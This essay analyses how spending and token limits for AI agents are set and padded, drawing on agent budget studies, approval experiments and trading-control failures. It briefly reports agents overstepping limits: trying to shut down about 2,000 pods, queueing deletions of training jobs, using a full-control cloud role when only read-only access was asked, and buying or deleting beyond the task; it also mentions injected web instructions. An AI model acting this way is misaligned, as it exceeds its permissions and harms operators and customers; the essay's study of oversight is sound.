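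Brannon, Hershberger and Brock (1999), in *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law*, considered the earlier evidence flawed and tested the law without setting a deadline. They asked students to judge four sets of photographs of faces, but told some of them before the third set that the fourth had been cancelled. Those students spent longer on the third set than students who still expected a fourth. The result held in two exact repetitions and in another study with a different task.

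Other findings about deadlines have been less reliable. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* repeated a well-known experiment on whether deadlines reduce procrastination and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance.

Organisations also spend more when they are about to lose unused money. Liebman and Mahoney studied purchases by the US federal government, where most budgets expire at the end of the fiscal year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and the computing projects bought then had lower quality ratings. Agencies may also fear that leaving money unspent will shrink next year's budget, which economists call the ratchet effect.

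Several of these causes don't apply to an AI agent. It loses nothing by leaving part of its limit unused, and it has no reason to put off the next task. Unlike the students, it may not have been told its limit. It also usually starts each run with no memory of the last one, so a generous limit on one run doesn't create a habit. But if an agent does expand its work, the operator pays for every extra step, which isn't the case when a person on a fixed salary works slowly.

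### Agents trained to fit a stated limit

Developers can train an agent to use its limit as a guide to how much work to do. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained two small language models on AppWorld, a test in which agents write short programs to carry out requests in simulated apps (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, 2026). The agents saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Depending on the experiment, the budget covered steps, tokens or calls to the apps.

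The researchers compared several ways of rewarding the agents. The simplest gave 1 for solving the task within the budget and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on rewards of this kind generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was higher, especially on hard tasks. Agents trained only to solve the task were also told the budget, but they used about the same number of steps and tokens whatever it was.

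Some of the extra steps probably came from agents doing less in each step. Three of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 app calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, but only 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. When the budget limited app calls instead of steps, the number of calls depended mostly on how hard the task was and changed little with the budget.

Success generally rose with spending, so the extra spending was not all waste. But on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, success levelled off at higher budgets, which is where a padded limit is most likely to fall.

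A trained agent might spend part of the padding because of how it was rewarded. Under the simplest reward, with a limit of $100, finishing a $40 task for $90 earns as much as finishing it for $40. Another reward penalized all spending as a share of the budget, so doubling the budget halved the penalty for each step. Early pressure to save did not reduce success much. On average, agents trained with this penalty were 3.75 percentage points behind the best method at each budget, compared with 3.33 for the simplest reward.

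Lamb and colleagues note that developers of some leading models already train with similar penalties. If this becomes common, agents may respond more strongly to their limits than agents in older experiments did.

### Agents that are only told their limit

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest case of spending that rose with a stated limit. It gave three models a price list on which a keyword search cost 18 units, reading a document cost 22, and a "deep research" tool cost 260. On 72 questions, a cheap search was enough to find the answer. The table shows average spending per question at each stated budget.

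| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

Two of the models spent more than 90 units on average when the budget was 90, so the budget was evidently not a hard stop. The stated budget still affected how much they spent. At the highest budget, Gemini bought deep research for 19% of the questions, although none needed it.

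On 115 other questions that did require deep research, a higher budget hardly helped. GPT-5.4 never bought deep research when the budget was too low to cover it. Among the budgets that could cover it, GPT-5.4 bought it once at the middle level and three times at the highest. The models tried each question only once per budget, so the exact averages are uncertain, but all three spent more on the easy questions with each increase in budget.

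A stated limit had much less effect in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026), which tested an open model on repairing short Python programs. When the instructions stated a budget of about 1,500 tokens that the software did not enforce, the agent used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, 8% less than the 10,088 it used without the stated budget.

The researchers also compared agents under the same enforced limit, telling some the limit and showing others an unrelated sentence of similar length. Agents told the limit used 609 tokens per run and solved 57.9% of the tasks, while the others used 602 and solved 60.7%. A running countdown of the remaining budget made no clear difference either.

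In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) got better results by adding advice on how to adapt to the remaining budget, which their agents saw after every tool call. The table compares these agents with agents that did not know their limit, on customer-service tasks and SWE-bench programming problems.

| Task | Limit on tool calls | Calls used, not told | Solved, not told | Calls used, told | Solved, told |
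|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 10 | 6.3 | 47.8% | 5.4 | 55.5% |
| Customer service | 30 | 6.6 | 59.0% | 6.7 | 61.4% |
| Customer service | 50 | 6.6 | 59.0% | 6.8 | 63.2% |
| Programming | 50 | 46.0 | 36.8% | 45.7 | 55.4% |
| Programming | 70 | 53.6 | 63.0% | 55.1 | 70.0% |

The customer-service tasks provide better evidence about padding, because a limit of 30 was already more than four times the average use. Raising it to 50 increased use by only 2% among the agents that were told the limit. The programming agents used many more calls under the higher limit, but the lower one had left them few calls to spare.

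Some of the benefit of telling the agents may have come from adding any text at all. Nabi and colleagues found that adding their unrelated sentence raised success by 7.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues had no such control, but their gain of 18.6 points on programming tasks with a limit of 50 is much larger.

The advice that Liu and colleagues gave their search agents could also lead an agent to search more when its limit is padded. The advice was to run three to five searches at a time while at least 70% of the budget remained, and fewer after that. With a limit of 30 searches, the larger batches end after nine searches. With a limit of 100, they continue for 30, even if the question is the same. Gleap's instruction to wrap up after three quarters of the budget has the same problem, because it takes effect at $30 under a $40 limit but at $75 under a $100 limit.

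Some software uses up the limit by design. Liu and colleagues also built BATS, a system that starts a new attempt after finding a plausible answer and continues until one of its tool budgets runs out. With a limit of 100 searches, BATS averaged 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10, compared with 10 cents for the ordinary agent. It answered 24.6% of questions correctly, while the ordinary agent answered 12.6%. A version of BATS that stopped once it had checked an answer got 18.7%. An operator who pads the limit on a system like this will pay for most of the padding on every run.

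Agents sometimes use less than the amount they are given. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), 22 agent set-ups chose baskets of goods for shoppers. When the shopper asked to spend "around" some amount, 36% of the baskets were priced below the acceptable range, and overspending was much less common. The agents often seemed to treat the amount as a maximum.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) cites a method for models that reason at length before giving a single answer. The method states a token budget, and it reduced token use by 68% with little loss of accuracy, though the models often exceeded very tight budgets. These results suggest that a moderate stated budget can shorten the models' reasoning, but they don't suggest that the models would use up a padded one.

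### Agents that do not know their limit

If an agent has no information about its limit, the limit can affect a run only by stopping it. Liu and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. About 9% of runs reached the lower limit and none reached the higher one, so the difference probably comes from runs that the lower limit would have stopped.

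A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made 22.8 searches under the lower limit and 29.9 under the higher one, but the lower limit had stopped 43% of its runs. Its accuracy rose only from 9% to 10%.

Higher limits can still increase these agents' token use because failed runs may continue until something stops them. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, runs without an enforced budget had a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. Of the 544 runs in which the agent had no budget information, 136 reached the ceiling and about 144 failed to solve the task. The average run used only about 10,000 tokens, so the runs that reached the ceiling must have used most of the total.

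If a quarter of runs always spend their whole limit, raising the limit by a dollar adds 25 cents to the average cost of a run. That is five times the increase in the worked example, where one run in twenty spent its whole limit.

### When the extra work is worth paying for

The cost of each additional solved task is a rough measure of waste. In the programming test by Liu and colleagues, raising the limit from 50 to 70 calls for agents that knew their limit increased the average cost per task from 18.9 to 23.3 cents and the success rate by 14.6 percentage points. Each additional solved task therefore cost about 30 cents, compared with an average of 34 cents per solved task at the lower limit, so the extra work was good value.

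The extra work was much less productive in the program-repair test. Moving from an enforced limit of about 1,500 tokens to the 40,000-token ceiling raised success from 53.5% to 73.5%, but each additional solved task took about 47,000 tokens, compared with an average of about 1,200 per solved task under the low limit. An operator might still use 40 times as many tokens for an important repair, but probably not for a routine one.

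Raising the limit helped more when it was very tight to begin with. On a separate set of 18 programs, Nabi and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 63.0% with enough tokens for roughly one attempt to 70.8% with enough for two and 82.4% with enough for four.

Other studies suggest that the benefits eventually run out. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), success on programming tasks rose with token use at first, then flattened or declined. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly made changes and reversed them without making progress. These studies compare runs that happened to use different numbers of tokens. Harder tasks use more tokens and fail more often, so the decline does not show that extra tokens made success less likely.

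Agents also do optional work without being told that they have money to spare. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded what a programming agent did after its own tests first passed. Work after that point accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one agent program and 66% in another. In the first program, the agent ended up submitting exactly the code that had first passed its tests in 80–87% of cases.

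Some of that work did fix mistakes. Stopping at a passing test could have saved at most 25% of total cost in the first program and at most 57% in the second without lowering success, and even that would have required knowing which code was correct. Yang and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their figures show how much optional work a limit could cut short, but not how much that work grows when the limit rises.

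### How extra use hides padding

A supercomputer job normally takes the same time whether its owner requests one hour or ten, so a record of a job finishing in 20 minutes shows that most of a ten-hour request was unnecessary. Records are less informative for an agent that adapts to its limit, because they show what it used under that limit rather than what the task needed.

Suppose a task costs $10 on average, and the operator reasonably sets a fixed limit of five times the average, or $50. Someone then raises the limit to $80 without a good reason. If the agent spends an extra 20 cents for each extra dollar of limit, the average cost rises to $16. Five times $16 is $80, so the records now seem to justify the padded limit. Utilisation also stays at 20% ($10 out of $50 before, $16 out of $80 after).

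If the agent spends only ten cents of each extra dollar, the average cost at the $80 limit is $13, and the operator's rule lowers the next limit to $65. After another review, it falls to $57.50, so the padding gradually disappears. At 30 cents, the average is $19 and the next limit is $95, so the padding grows. In general, padding sustains itself if

limit as a multiple of average use × extra spending per extra dollar of limit ≥ 1

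Fixed limits are more vulnerable to self-sustaining padding because they have to be set at a larger multiple of the average cost. In the worked example, the best fixed limit was about six times the average cost, while the best raisable limit was about 1.6 times. Padding would sustain itself under the fixed limit if the agent spent about 16 cents of each dollar added to the limit. Under the raisable limit, the agent would have to spend more than 60 cents.

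On the easy questions in *EcoAgent-Bench*, raising the stated budget from 90 to 480 units increased spending by about 0.14 units per extra unit of budget for GPT-5.4, 0.18 for Claude Sonnet and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for Claude Sonnet and Gemini are high enough to sustain padding at a multiple of six. On the customer-service tasks, raising the limit from 30 to 50 calls added less than 0.01 calls per extra call allowed, so the padding would quickly show up in the records. Operators would have to measure how much their own agents' use rises with the limit by running similar tasks under different limits.

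Not telling the agent its limit would keep the records of successful runs more informative, though failed runs could still inflate the average. However, the agent could then no longer plan around its budget, which helped a lot in the programming test, where the limit was tight, but only a little in the customer-service test, where it was loose. Hiding the limit therefore does the least harm when the limit is generous, which is also when padding is most likely.

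## Does a padded limit still protect?

Most runs finish far below a generous limit, so an operator can use one for months without finding out whether it protects against anything. Whether it does depends on which runs reach it and how much damage they can do before it stops them.

### Which runs reach the limit

An ordinary run finishes well below the limit, so padding makes no difference to it unless the agent adapts its work to the limit. Padding helps a run finish when the task needs more than anyone expected and the agent is still making progress.

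Padding lets a faulty run spend more money, because often only the limit will stop it. The agent may be stuck in a loop, working on the wrong problem, or following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes an agent program that asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until the reply is in a format the program can read. If the replies stay unreadable, the loop never ends, and each new request costs money. The researchers scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and found loops of this general kind in 47. A scan of code can't show how often such loops occur in practice.

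Failed runs tend to use more tokens than completed ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues gave the same six-step programming task to seven agent programs running various models. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. However, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that this pattern can mislead. Each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones, partly because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. On the same task, though, the agents that succeeded took about 10% more steps than the agents that failed.

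Reaching a tight limit is weak evidence of a fault. In *DetourBench* (2026), agents searched records and then acted on what they found. The limit was 1.5 times the minimum number of steps needed to complete the task, and nobody could raise it mid-run. Of 375 runs, 99 failed, and 95 of those had used the whole limit. They typically ended three steps from the goal, and only 7.6% of their steps were invalid or repeated. Most of them seem to have been working properly and to have needed only a slightly higher limit.

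Reaching a loose limit is much stronger evidence of a fault than reaching a tight one. Suppose one run in twenty is faulty and spends whatever the limit allows, while the costs of the other runs follow the distribution from the earlier worked example, with a median of $10. The table shows how many of 1,000 runs would reach each amount if nothing stopped them earlier.

| Amount spent | Healthy runs | Faulty runs | Share that are faulty |
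|---|---|---|---|
| $26 | 161 | 50 | 24% |
| $52 | 47 | 50 | 51% |
| $60 | 35 | 50 | 59% |
| $104 | 9 | 50 | 85% |

A run that reaches $104 is very probably faulty, but by then it has spent $104.

### The margin in the worked example

In that example, the best limit was $26 if someone could raise it mid-run and $104 if nobody could. Suppose the agent sends requests to a customer's computer system, and a looping agent will have sent enough to crash it after about $60 of work. The $26 limit is $34 below this harm threshold. The $104 limit is $44 above it, so a faulty run can crash the system long before the software stops the run, even though none of the $104 was padding when judged by the operator's own costs.

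Holding the fixed limit at $60 would prevent the crash, at a price. The limit would cut off about 3.7% of healthy runs instead of 1%, and the extra lost runs would cost the operator about $5.40 per run on average. The lower limit saves $2.20 in the other costs that the model counts, which leaves a net cost of about $3.20 per run. (It is closer to $2.40 after counting the money that the cut-off runs no longer spend.)

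Whether the lower limit is worth $3.20 depends on how common faults are. If one run in twenty is faulty, it is worth it when crossing the threshold does more than about $64 of damage, on top of the wasted spending. If one run in a thousand is faulty, the damage must exceed about $3,200. Because the operator pays the $3.20 and the customer suffers the crash, an operator who sets the limit alone may stay at $104 even when $60 would be better overall.

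### How far a raisable limit can drift

A fair comparison between the $104 fixed limit and the $26 raisable limit must account for top-ups. If each top-up adds another $26, the limit rises to $52, $78 and then $104, so after three top-ups a faulty run can spend as much as it could under the fixed limit. Two top-ups are enough for it to pass the $60 threshold, so the raisable limit prevents the crash only if the approver refuses one of the first two requests.

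Suppose the approver grants each request from a faulty run with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that the run gets past $60 is then p², and the average final limit is

26 / (1 − p)

This average is below $104 as long as the approver refuses more than a quarter of the requests.

No known study has measured how often people grant top-ups to faulty runs, but researchers have measured how often people approve actions an agent should not take. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions the agent proposed, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond its assigned task.

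One group approved or refused every action. Another decided only on actions that an automated reviewer referred to them, which included all seven. A third set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, publishing, deleting and reading private data.

People in the third group could have decided in advance, but they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and only 16 to "never". They then approved 67% of the requests they saw for actions beyond the task. Overall, they blocked only 40% of such actions, while the group that decided on every action blocked 60%. The groups weren't strictly comparable, because people in the third group saw a request only if their own rule called for one. Still, many people seem to prefer to leave the decision open, and then say yes when asked.

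The table applies these approval rates to top-ups, along with the rate from Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands.

| Approver | Share approved | Chance that a faulty run passes $60 | Average final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan: decided on every action | 40% | 16% | $44 |
| Yan: decided on referred actions | 46% | 21% | $48 |
| Yan: set own rules | 67% | 45% | $78 |
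| Anthropic's testers | 86% | 75% | $191 |

Under the fixed $104 limit, every faulty run that keeps spending passes $60, so even the least careful approvers in the table would stop some runs that the fixed limit would not. But they would also let faulty runs spend more on average, because the software has no final limit that stops a run even if they approve more spending. A fixed limit of $60 would prevent the crash more often than any of these approvers.

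These figures are rough, because deciding whether to spend another $26 is not the same as judging a command. By the time a run makes its second top-up request, it has cost more than 95% of healthy runs do. If the approver had granted every first request, about half of second requests would come from faulty runs. An approver who knew this might look closely. But a faulty run can look useful. In Yan's experiment, more than 80% of people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

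Some people stop deciding at all. Anthropic reports that 62% of its programming agent's users have bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom. Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) quotes a programmer who was clicking "Continue" "like it's my full-time job". GitHub's chief executive replied by pointing to a setting that automatically approves the agent's tool requests.

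*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

If a limit needs only one or two top-ups, the operator has much less reason to automate their approval. If the operator automates it anyway, the run effectively has no limit.

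### Hard and soft limits in share trading

Trading firms have used soft and hard blocks side by side. A soft block warns the trader, who can override it, while a hard block stops the order and the trader can't override it.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity box, creating an order for $444 billion. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the system listed 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time, and the trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, and later automatic controls suspended most of the rest. The trader cancelled the order after about 14 minutes, but by then the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

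The soft blocks stopped nothing that morning, so the case supports limits that people can't override. But the hard block on each share order was $2 billion, 40 times the $50 million soft block. The FCA judged the hard block "set too high to be effective", and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's other main financial regulator, also criticises the level of the hard blocks and notes repeated earlier warnings to the firm about its trading controls.

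London also had no hard block on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had one of $4 billion, about 69 times what the trader intended to sell. The FCA concluded that a block on the total would have stopped the entire order, because the mistaken order was more than a hundred times larger than New York's limit. A heavily padded limit can work very well if the fault it has to stop is large enough.

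Merrill Lynch's hard blocks were too high to stop the faults that occurred. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, found that the firm had disrupted markets at least 15 times in less than two years. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes a mistaken order for 381,020 shares of Qualys, which sent the price down by more than 99% in under two seconds. That order was less than a tenth of the lowest share limit on most orders from the unit involved.

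Senior managers of the trading units had chosen many of these limits. In its periodic reviews, Merrill Lynch confirmed that the blocks worked as designed but never checked whether the limits were low enough to be useful. During the SEC's investigation, the firm cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. An operator of AI agents could make the same mistake by testing that a run stops at $104 without considering what the agent could do before then.

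Goldman Sachs staff overrode limits that were working. In August 2013, a software error sent out about 16,000 options orders at the wrong price. Automatic circuit breakers blocked outgoing messages when there were too many, but an employee lifted several of the blocks (SEC, 2015). According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, the control staff responsible did not fully understand the firm's policy on lifting blocks. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, and it lost about $38 million.

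These cases come from regulators' investigations of incidents, so they are little help in estimating how often either kind of limit fails, but they do show how each kind fails. A limit that people can override can fail because they override it, sometimes without reading the warning. A limit they can't override may be set so high that the damage happens below it.

### Many runs at once

A limit of $104 per run can permit a far larger loss if the same fault affects many runs. Suppose 40 agents rely on one search tool, and a fault in the tool makes them all loop. With $104 limits, they can spend $4,160 between them. If the organisation can afford to lose only $2,400, it has to lower each limit to $60 or less, or keep the $104 limit and run no more than 23 agents at once.

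A shared cap on the total often works better, because expensive and cheap runs partly cancel out. In the worked example, 40 healthy runs with $104 limits would cost about $640 on average. If their costs are independent, the total would exceed $1,000 less than 1% of the time. The organisation could therefore also cap the group at $1,000 and rarely interrupt healthy runs. But this cap would not stop a single faulty run from passing its own $60 threshold.

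The shared cap also depends on correct counting. In one of Khan's tests, helper agents drawing on the same budget at the same time overspent in all 30 trials when the software let them use the same money twice, and in none of 30 when it prevented this. Goldman Sachs checked its use of capital against its overall limit only every 30 minutes, had no automatic way to stop orders that would exceed the limit, and left several business units out of the calculation for months.

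### Warnings that come too late

Padding a limit delays any safeguard that triggers at a percentage of it, as Gleap's does. At about 80% of the limit, Microsoft's TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer from what it already has. With a $104 limit, this would happen at about $83, after the damage in the worked example. Guild also warns administrators when spending reaches 80% of a budget.

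*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested earlier warnings on agents that answer questions about long videos. On 217 questions that tended to make the agents loop, warnings that began after 65% of the limit was used reduced average token use by about 12%. In the example, 65% of the $104 limit is $68, and a warning would have to come before 58%, or about $60, to be useful. Operators can avoid this problem by setting warnings in dollars, based on what similar runs usually cost.

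TokenOps also has checks that don't depend on how much money is left. If an agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, the software first prompts it to change course and then stops it. This check can catch a looping agent at $15 even if the limit is $104. It is less likely to catch an agent working steadily on the wrong problem, because each step may be new and valid.

### When one action is enough

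Tokens are the easiest case for a limit because a faulty run wastes them gradually, whereas money can be lost all at once. If an agent has to buy a $45 ticket and may spend up to $100, an attacker who takes control of it may be able to spend the whole $100 in one purchase, including the $55 the agent didn't need.

Limiting the number of deletions may not help at all. Suppose an agent has to delete three old files, and its limit is ten deletions. Most of the extra seven are probably padding. But if the agent can also delete the customer database, one deletion is enough to cause harm, so reducing the limit to three would not make the run safe.

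Anthropic describes a case at the company in which an agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 pods, the small units in which its cloud software runs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked both attempts, though Anthropic sells this check and so has an interest in reporting its successes. No plausible token limit would have prevented the damage, because a command that deletes a great deal can cost less than a cent to write.

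Preventing such actions requires restricting what the agent may do or checking each dangerous action separately. Asking a person for approval is not always enough. In Yan's experiment, 35% to 59% of people, depending on the group, approved permanently deleting the timesheet when the software asked.

### How high the limit may go

A serious argument for a padded fixed limit, such as $104, is that the operator knows before the run starts roughly the most it can spend. Someone can approve or refuse that amount before any half-finished work is at stake. If the limit can be raised mid-run, nobody can know the largest possible loss in advance. The padding may not matter much if a fault only wastes money and the organisation can afford to lose $104.

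A limit above the harm threshold can't prevent the harm that occurs at the threshold. If the customer's system crashes at $60, an agent that stops at $104 stops too late to prevent the crash. The fixed limit might still prevent further damage, which is worth something, but the operator shouldn't count it as protection against the crash.

The harm threshold should therefore set the highest permissible limit, whatever the task needs. Since most software checks spending between steps, the limit also has to allow for the cost of the last step:

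highest safe limit = harm threshold − the most that one step can cost

If a step can cost up to $2, the highest safe limit in the example is $58. An operator who wants a $104 limit can accept the additional cut-offs, split the task into parts that fit under $58, or decide not to give the task to an agent. Splitting works only if something checks the result between the parts. Otherwise, a faulty run continues under the next limit.

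Reviewing the padding would have little benefit when the harm threshold is far above the limit. The reviewer's time would be better spent on limits close to or above their harm thresholds.

This calculation has to start from the possible damage, because a good reason for needing more doesn't make the extra amount safe. Citigroup had a control that paused trading in a stock when its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when share prices were swinging widely at the start of the pandemic, it raised that trigger to 15%, presumably because normal trading kept setting it off. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the mistaken order in 2022. Citigroup then restored the 5% trigger within four days, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more of the trades.

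The same maximum should apply to the total after any top-ups. In the worked example, the operator could start at $26 and allow one top-up to $52, but have the software refuse any increase beyond $58. A careless approver could then waste some money but could not let the run crash the customer's system.

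## How can operators be led to set limits close to what a task needs?

A ceiling below the harm threshold can keep a faulty run from doing unacceptable damage, but operators can still pad their limits up to that ceiling. They do this partly because they don't know what a run will need, and partly because they benefit from a high limit while other people bear much of the risk. Records of past runs can reduce the uncertainty. Bonuses, charges and outside review can change what operators gain from asking for too much.

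### Setting limits from past runs

SafeWall, the system that Xu and colleagues built for supercomputers, recommends a time limit for each job in three steps:

1. A model forecasts the running time from the details of the job and the user's earlier jobs.
2. The software takes the past jobs that ran longer than forecast and finds how much extra time would have been enough for 90% of them.
3. It calculates the same figure from the user's own past jobs, blends the two figures, and adds the result to the forecast.

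The blend depends on n, the number of the user's past jobs that ran longer than forecast:

buffer = (n × user's figure + 10 × general figure) / (n + 10)

Suppose the general figure is 10 minutes, but this user's jobs would have needed 40. If only five of the user's jobs have overrun, the buffer is 20 minutes. If 90 have, it is 37 minutes, because 90 overruns are good evidence that the user's jobs are hard to predict.

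Xu and colleagues tested SafeWall on six and a half years of records from Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne. They fitted it to the first 80% of jobs, then checked how its limits would have worked for the rest. The table compares SafeWall with simpler methods. The error is the average gap between the limit and the actual running time.

| Limit | Jobs it would have stopped | Average error |
|---|---|---|
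| Forecast alone | 47.8% | 57 seconds |
| Forecast + 30 seconds | 7.1% | 78 seconds |
| SafeWall | 4.3% | 92 seconds |
| Model trained to forecast a high value | 5.6% | 159 seconds |
| Forecast + 10% or 15% | 2.6% | 384 seconds |
| Forecast + 20% | 1.1% | 547 seconds |

SafeWall stopped far fewer jobs than the plain forecast, but its error was about half a minute larger. Adding 20% stopped even fewer jobs, but it gave long jobs a lot of time they didn't need. On four other systems, SafeWall reduced the share of jobs stopped from 48–49% to 5–7%, though the limits became looser. At MetaCentrum, a Czech network of 47 computer clusters, the average score for closeness to the actual running time (1 is perfect) fell from 0.84 to 0.69.

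Xu and colleagues set a target of 10%, but the software stopped only about 5% of jobs, because the target applies only to jobs that ran longer than forecast, which are about half of the total. An operator who copies the method should check whether the rate they set applies to all jobs or only to those that run longer than forecast.

The forecasts for Theta were also unusually good, accounting for 98% of the variation in running time. The best agent forecasts in the tests by Bai and colleagues accounted for about 15% of the variation in token use, so the same method would give AI agents much larger buffers.

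### A procedure for agent runs

An operator of AI agents could adapt the method as follows:

1. Choose the share of healthy runs that the limit may stop. In the worked example, where losing a run costs $200, the best share is about 1%.
2. Collect past runs of the same kind of task, with the same model and agent software.
3. Divide the cost of each run by the forecast for it.
4. Find the ratio that only the chosen share of runs exceeded, and multiply the new forecast by it.
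5. If the result is above the highest safe limit, use the safe limit or split the task.

Ratios suit agents better than SafeWall's fixed amounts, because agents' costs vary more on expensive tasks. If nobody made forecasts, operators can use the median cost of similar runs instead.

If a new run resembles the past ones, its ratio of actual to forecast cost is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. With 99 past runs, it has a 1% chance of exceeding the highest ratio and a 5% chance of exceeding the fifth highest. Suppose those ratios are 6 and 4. A task forecast to cost $10 then gets a limit of $60 if the operator accepts a 1% chance of a cut-off, or $40 if the operator accepts a 5% chance.

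An operator needs many past runs to set a limit that very few runs will reach. In an earlier example, the best fixed limit for a $10 forecast was $75, which stops about 0.4% of runs. Finding that limit from records alone would take about 260 past runs. A team with only a few runs could blend its own ratio with the whole organisation's, as SafeWall does for new users.

Dividing by the forecast also cancels out consistent exaggeration. If an operator doubles every forecast, every ratio halves and the limits stay the same. The operator gains only by exaggerating more than usual on a particular task.

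An organisation can test limits of this kind before enforcing them. In *Evaluating the Impact of Soft Walltimes on Job Scheduling Performance*, Klusáček and Chlumský (2019) simulated a scheduler that plans with a refined estimate of a job's runtime but kills the job only when it exceeds the time the user requested. For agents, exceeding the figure from the records could at first trigger only a warning. After a few months, the organisation would know how many healthy runs enforcing this limit would have stopped.

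### Runs that distort the records

Each limit affects the records used to set the next one. In the worked example, a $26 limit stops 17% of healthy runs, and each is recorded as costing $26, however much it would have needed to finish. Suppose the operator discards these runs as incomplete and picks a limit that only 1% of the others exceeded. The new limit is about $25. After another review it is about $24, and it keeps falling although the task hasn't changed.

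Xu and colleagues recommend treating a job that reached its limit as evidence that it needed at least that much. The operator in the example knows that half of the runs cost less than $10 and 83% cost less than $26. A lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1 fits both facts, and it puts 1% of runs above about $102. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution above $26, where the operator has no data. To collect data there, the operator could choose one run in ten at random and give it a higher limit from the start, as long as that limit is safe.

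Faulty runs, such as the retry loops that Khan catalogued, distort the records in the opposite direction. Suppose the limit is $200 and 5% of runs loop until the software stops them. At least 5% of the recorded costs are then $200, so a rule that allows 1% of runs to reach the limit would never lower it. The same would be true of a $2,000 limit. Once the operator removes the faulty runs from the records, the rule gives a limit of about $102.

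Someone has to decide which of the stopped runs were faulty. With the fault rate in the worked example, about three quarters of the runs that reach $26 are healthy but expensive, while 85% of those that reach $104 are faulty. Keeping all the stopped runs in the data would therefore make a high limit too high, and discarding them all would make a low limit too low. A run that made the same request 400 times is easy to classify, but it is harder to classify one that slowly tried one repair after another.

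The operator may want to classify faulty runs as healthy, because that supports a higher limit. A second person could check for this by classifying a sample of the same runs without seeing the operator's labels.

Operators could also avoid limits based on past records by describing a routine task as new. SafeWall uses the user's request when it doesn't have enough history, which happened for about 15% of the jobs Xu and colleagues prepared for their main test. If a similar rule applied to agents, an operator who kept inventing task categories could keep choosing the limits. A reviewer would see many supposedly new tasks whose resource use closely matches that of an old category.

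### Why low use can lead to waste

Once operators know that past use determines future limits, they have a reason to use more. If the limit is set at five times the average cost of an operator's runs, an operator whose runs average $10 gets a limit of $50. Writing clearer instructions could bring the average down to $8, but the limit would then fall to $40. Wasting $2 per run would raise the limit to $60.

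This is the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to set future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". A factory that produces more this year earns a reward but faces a harder target next year, so its manager may hold back output. With spending limits, the equivalent of holding back output is to avoid looking thrifty.

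Laboratory studies have reproduced the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back output because they expect higher output to bring tougher requirements or lower pay. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial effect that nearly vanished when there was competition in the labour market. In an experiment by Depew with a real work task, the effect re-emerged when workers could communicate. Both findings suggest that operators in one company would be vulnerable to the effect, since they can usually talk to each other and few can take their work to a rival that offers better limits.

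Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) show in *The Ratchet Effect* that the usual statistical tests can find a ratchet effect where there is none.

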